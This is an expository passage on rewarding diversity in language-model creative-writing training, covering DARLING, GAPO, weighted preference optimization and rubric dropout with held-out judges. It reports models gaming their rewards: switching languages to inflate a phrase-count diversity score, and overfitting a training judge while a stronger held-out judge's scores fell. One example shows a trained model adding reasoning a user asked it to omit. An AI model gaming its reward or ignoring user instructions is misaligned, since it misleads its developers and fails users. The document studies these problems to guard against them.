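Suppose one model always tells the same thousand-word story about Marta and the ferry, choosing between two equally likely synonyms at each word. Its entropy is one bit per word, and it can produce 2¹⁰⁰⁰ different texts. A second model starts by picking one of 16 equally likely, unrelated plots, and it writes each plot in the same words every time. Its entropy is four bits per story, or 0.004 bits per word over a thousand words. That is 250 times lower than the first model's, yet an editor who received stories from both would find the second model's far more varied.

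Real models fall between these extremes, but in Karouzos and colleagues' study of Olmo, the wording of stories became more varied during training while their meanings became more alike. High entropy is worth preserving whether or not readers notice any variety, because a model that still tries different words can discover better ones and so keep improving. To measure uniformity, Motwani and colleagues would need to compare many stories that the trained model wrote for the same prompt.

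### Rewarding answers for being different

Uniformity is a property of a set, so a reward has to depend on the set to prevent it. Li, Zhang and colleagues designed a method called DARLING for this purpose. The model writes eight answers to a prompt, and a separate program decides which of them mean the same thing. An answer's distinctness is the share of the other answers that differ from it:

distinctness = (number of other answers with a different meaning) / (n − 1)

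reward = quality × distinctness

Here n is the number of answers. Suppose five of eight stories open at a kitchen window, two with an unanswered phone, and one with an unopened letter.

| Opening | Quality | Distinctness | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Window (five stories) | 0.9 | 3/7 | 0.39 |
| Phone (two stories) | 0.8 | 6/7 | 0.69 |
| Letter (one story) | 0.7 | 7/7 | 0.70 |

The letter now gets the highest reward, although its quality is the lowest. Multiplication keeps nonsense from getting a high reward, since a unique story with a quality of 0.1 would get only 0.1. The letter's advantage also shrinks as the model writes letters more often, which an ordinary originality bonus can't achieve.

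Rewarding distinctness changes the result of the earlier example, in which a judge gave the window opening 1.1, the phone 1, and the letter and the timetable 0.5 each. With a weak penalty, ordinary training used the window 99.5 percent of the time. With distinctness included, the window's expected reward is 1.1 × (1 − its share of the stories), and the phone's is 1 × (1 − its share). Ignoring the penalty, both earn about 0.52 when the window has 52 percent of the stories and the phone has 48 percent. A rare opening with a quality of 0.5 earns at most 0.5, so the letter and the timetable would still nearly disappear. DARLING protects variety among answers that the reward model or judge scores as similar in quality.

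Li and colleagues trained two Llama models on 10,000 requests from real conversations, using a reward model to score quality. The creative-writing scores in the table are ratings from head-to-head comparisons judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

| Model | Training | Distinct answers per prompt | Creative-writing rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | None | 5.28 | 636 |
| | Quality only | 2.08 | 659 |
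| | DARLING | 5.49 | 905 |
| 70 billion parameters | None | 2.95 | 737 |
| | Quality only | 2.31 | 1261 |
| | DARLING | 4.26 | 1531 |

The models improved in both quality and variety. Li and colleagues think rewarding different answers made the models explore more during training and so find better ones. The smaller model did especially well on judges' criteria for originality and avoiding cliché.

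In further experiments with DARLING, adding standardized quality and distinctness scores worked nearly as well as multiplying them, and gave 5.23 distinct answers. Measuring distinctness by counting phrases that appear in only one answer, instead of by comparing meanings, gave similar quality but only 3.59 distinct answers. In mathematics, models exploited the phrase count by switching languages or commenting on how hard the problem was. DARLING omits division by the standard deviation, and restoring that step reduced the number of distinct answers from 5.49 to 3.35.

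The figures for variety are probably too favorable. The program that judged meaning during training was built from the same human annotations as the one used in the test, so the models were trained on something close to the test's definition of a different answer. That definition is also harder to apply to stories than to short answers, because two stories with different characters and settings could count as different even if they share the kind of emotional arc that the workshop paper on story plots examined.

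Another problem appears in one of the paper's own examples, where a user asks for one shop that sells leather wallets, without the reasoning. The original model answered "Amazon" all four times. The trained model named Fossil once, Coach once and Bellroy twice, but gave the reasoning the user had asked it to leave out.

Anschel, Shoshan and colleagues (2025) take a similar approach in *Group-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Output Diversity in Large Language Models*. Their method, GAPO, calculates rewards over the whole group of answers. In their main demonstration, a prompt has a list of valid answers, and the reward encourages the model to use them all equally often. A simple reward with this property would be:

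reward = 1 − (share of the group that gave the same answer), for a valid answer

reward = 0, for an invalid answer

If a model is asked to name a river eight times and answers "the Nile" six times and "the Danube" twice, each Nile answer receives a reward of 0.25 and each Danube answer 0.75. This directly discourages uniformity but does little about mediocrity, because it judges quality only by whether an answer is valid. The method suits questions with a known set of answers better than stories, where someone first has to decide which stories count as the same.

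Preference training can make a similar correction with stories that already exist. In ordinary direct preference optimization, a training program takes a preferred story w and a rejected story l for the same prompt, and reduces this loss:

loss = −log σ(β[log(π(w)/π₀(w)) − log(π(l)/π₀(l))])

The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the model comes to favor w over l more than it did before training. Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing*, multiply the loss by the preferred story's deviation, which is how far it differs from the other stories for its prompt:

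weighted loss = deviation of w × loss

If readers prefer a timetable story with a deviation of 0.8 and a window story with a deviation of 0.2, the timetable story influences training four times as much. The model still learns only from stories that someone preferred, so the method addresses both faults. Chung and colleagues report that an 8-billion-parameter model came close to a collection of human stories in variety and to GPT-4o in quality. But the training data has to include good, unusual stories, and the model can't learn from an opening that no story in the collection uses.

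An earlier method, DivPO, chooses pairs instead of weighting them. It takes the most distinctive of the high-quality answers as the preferred one and the least distinctive answer as the rejected one. In Li and colleagues' comparison, it kept 4.34 distinct answers but raised the creative-writing rating only from 636 to 639.

A developer could combine a reward for variety with a rubric, but the combination won't necessarily work. Motwani and colleagues tried adding a bonus for stories that differed from the rest of their group in the model's internal representation:

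reward = weighted share of wins + 0.1 × standardized bonus

The win rate on FictionBench fell from 73.9 to 60.0 percent, although the score on another writing test rose slightly. Standardizing the bonus may partly explain the drop. Like dividing rewards by a small standard deviation, it turns tiny differences among eight similar stories into large ones, so a story can earn the bonus for a difference no reader would notice. DARLING's distinctness score, by contrast, is zero when all eight stories mean the same thing.

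### Testing with judges and criteria kept out of training

A developer who evaluates a model with the same judge and rubric used to train it can't tell whether the model has improved or just learned to exploit them. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) show in *Rubric Dropout* how large the difference can be. They trained models on medical and science rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 training steps, they tested each model on new prompts with different rubrics. Both GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model from another company, scored the answers.

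In medicine, the two judges' scores rose together at first. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's kept climbing to 72 percent. In science, the stronger judge's score fell about 22 points from its peak within 600 steps. Strictness alone can't explain why one score fell while the other rose, because a stricter judge would give lower scores throughout. The stronger judge costs at least 20 times as much per word, which makes it expensive to use on every training answer but affordable for occasional tests.

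Yang and colleagues leave out a random 30 to 50 percent of the criteria at each training step. They score all the answers to a prompt on the same reduced rubric, so the scores remain comparable, but no single criterion is certain to count every time. If a rubric contains three versions of the same requirement, a dropout rate of 50 percent removes all three only one time in eight. A variant of the method therefore groups similar criteria and drops them as a block.

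For Yang and colleagues' largest model, dropping about half the criteria raised the average score from the stronger judge late in training from 28.2 to 30.1 percent in medicine and from 50.4 to 57.4 percent in science. Peak scores rose much less, from 31.2 to 31.5 percent in medicine and from 67.5 to 69.8 percent in science. A developer who tracked the stronger judge's scores and stopped training at the peak would therefore get most of the benefit without dropping criteria. Yang and colleagues also report that late in training, answers stayed varied with this dropout and became template-like without it.

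The evidence in fiction is mixed. When Motwani and colleagues added dropout to training with a fixed rubric, the win rate rose from 57.5 to 65.7 percent on FictionBench but fell from 61.1 to 55.4 percent on another creative-writing test.

The other experiments kept some parts of their evaluation separate from training and shared others.

| Experiment | Kept out of training | Shared with training |
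|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Physicians' criteria | GPT-4.1, which wrote the rubrics and chose the winners |
| Meta's RL-XAR | The judge for final scores, 38 human judgments | The method for writing rubrics |
| Motwani and colleagues | Three judges, two public tests, three human readers | Broad qualities such as plot and originality |
| Li, Zhang and colleagues | Judges of quality | Annotations that define a different answer |

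A separate judge is less of a safeguard in fiction than in medicine. If language models from different companies all tend to rate predictable prose highly, a second model may give high scores to the same dull stories as the first. Human readers are a better check on mediocrity. They don't need to read everything, since 38 judgments were enough to detect Meta's improvement over its untrained model.

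Uniformity needs a separate check. A developer could have the trained and untrained models each write 50 stories for the same new prompt, then count how many of each model's stories share an opening, a setting or an emotional arc. The features should be ones that training didn't reward, because a model trained to vary its openings may still give every story the same ending.
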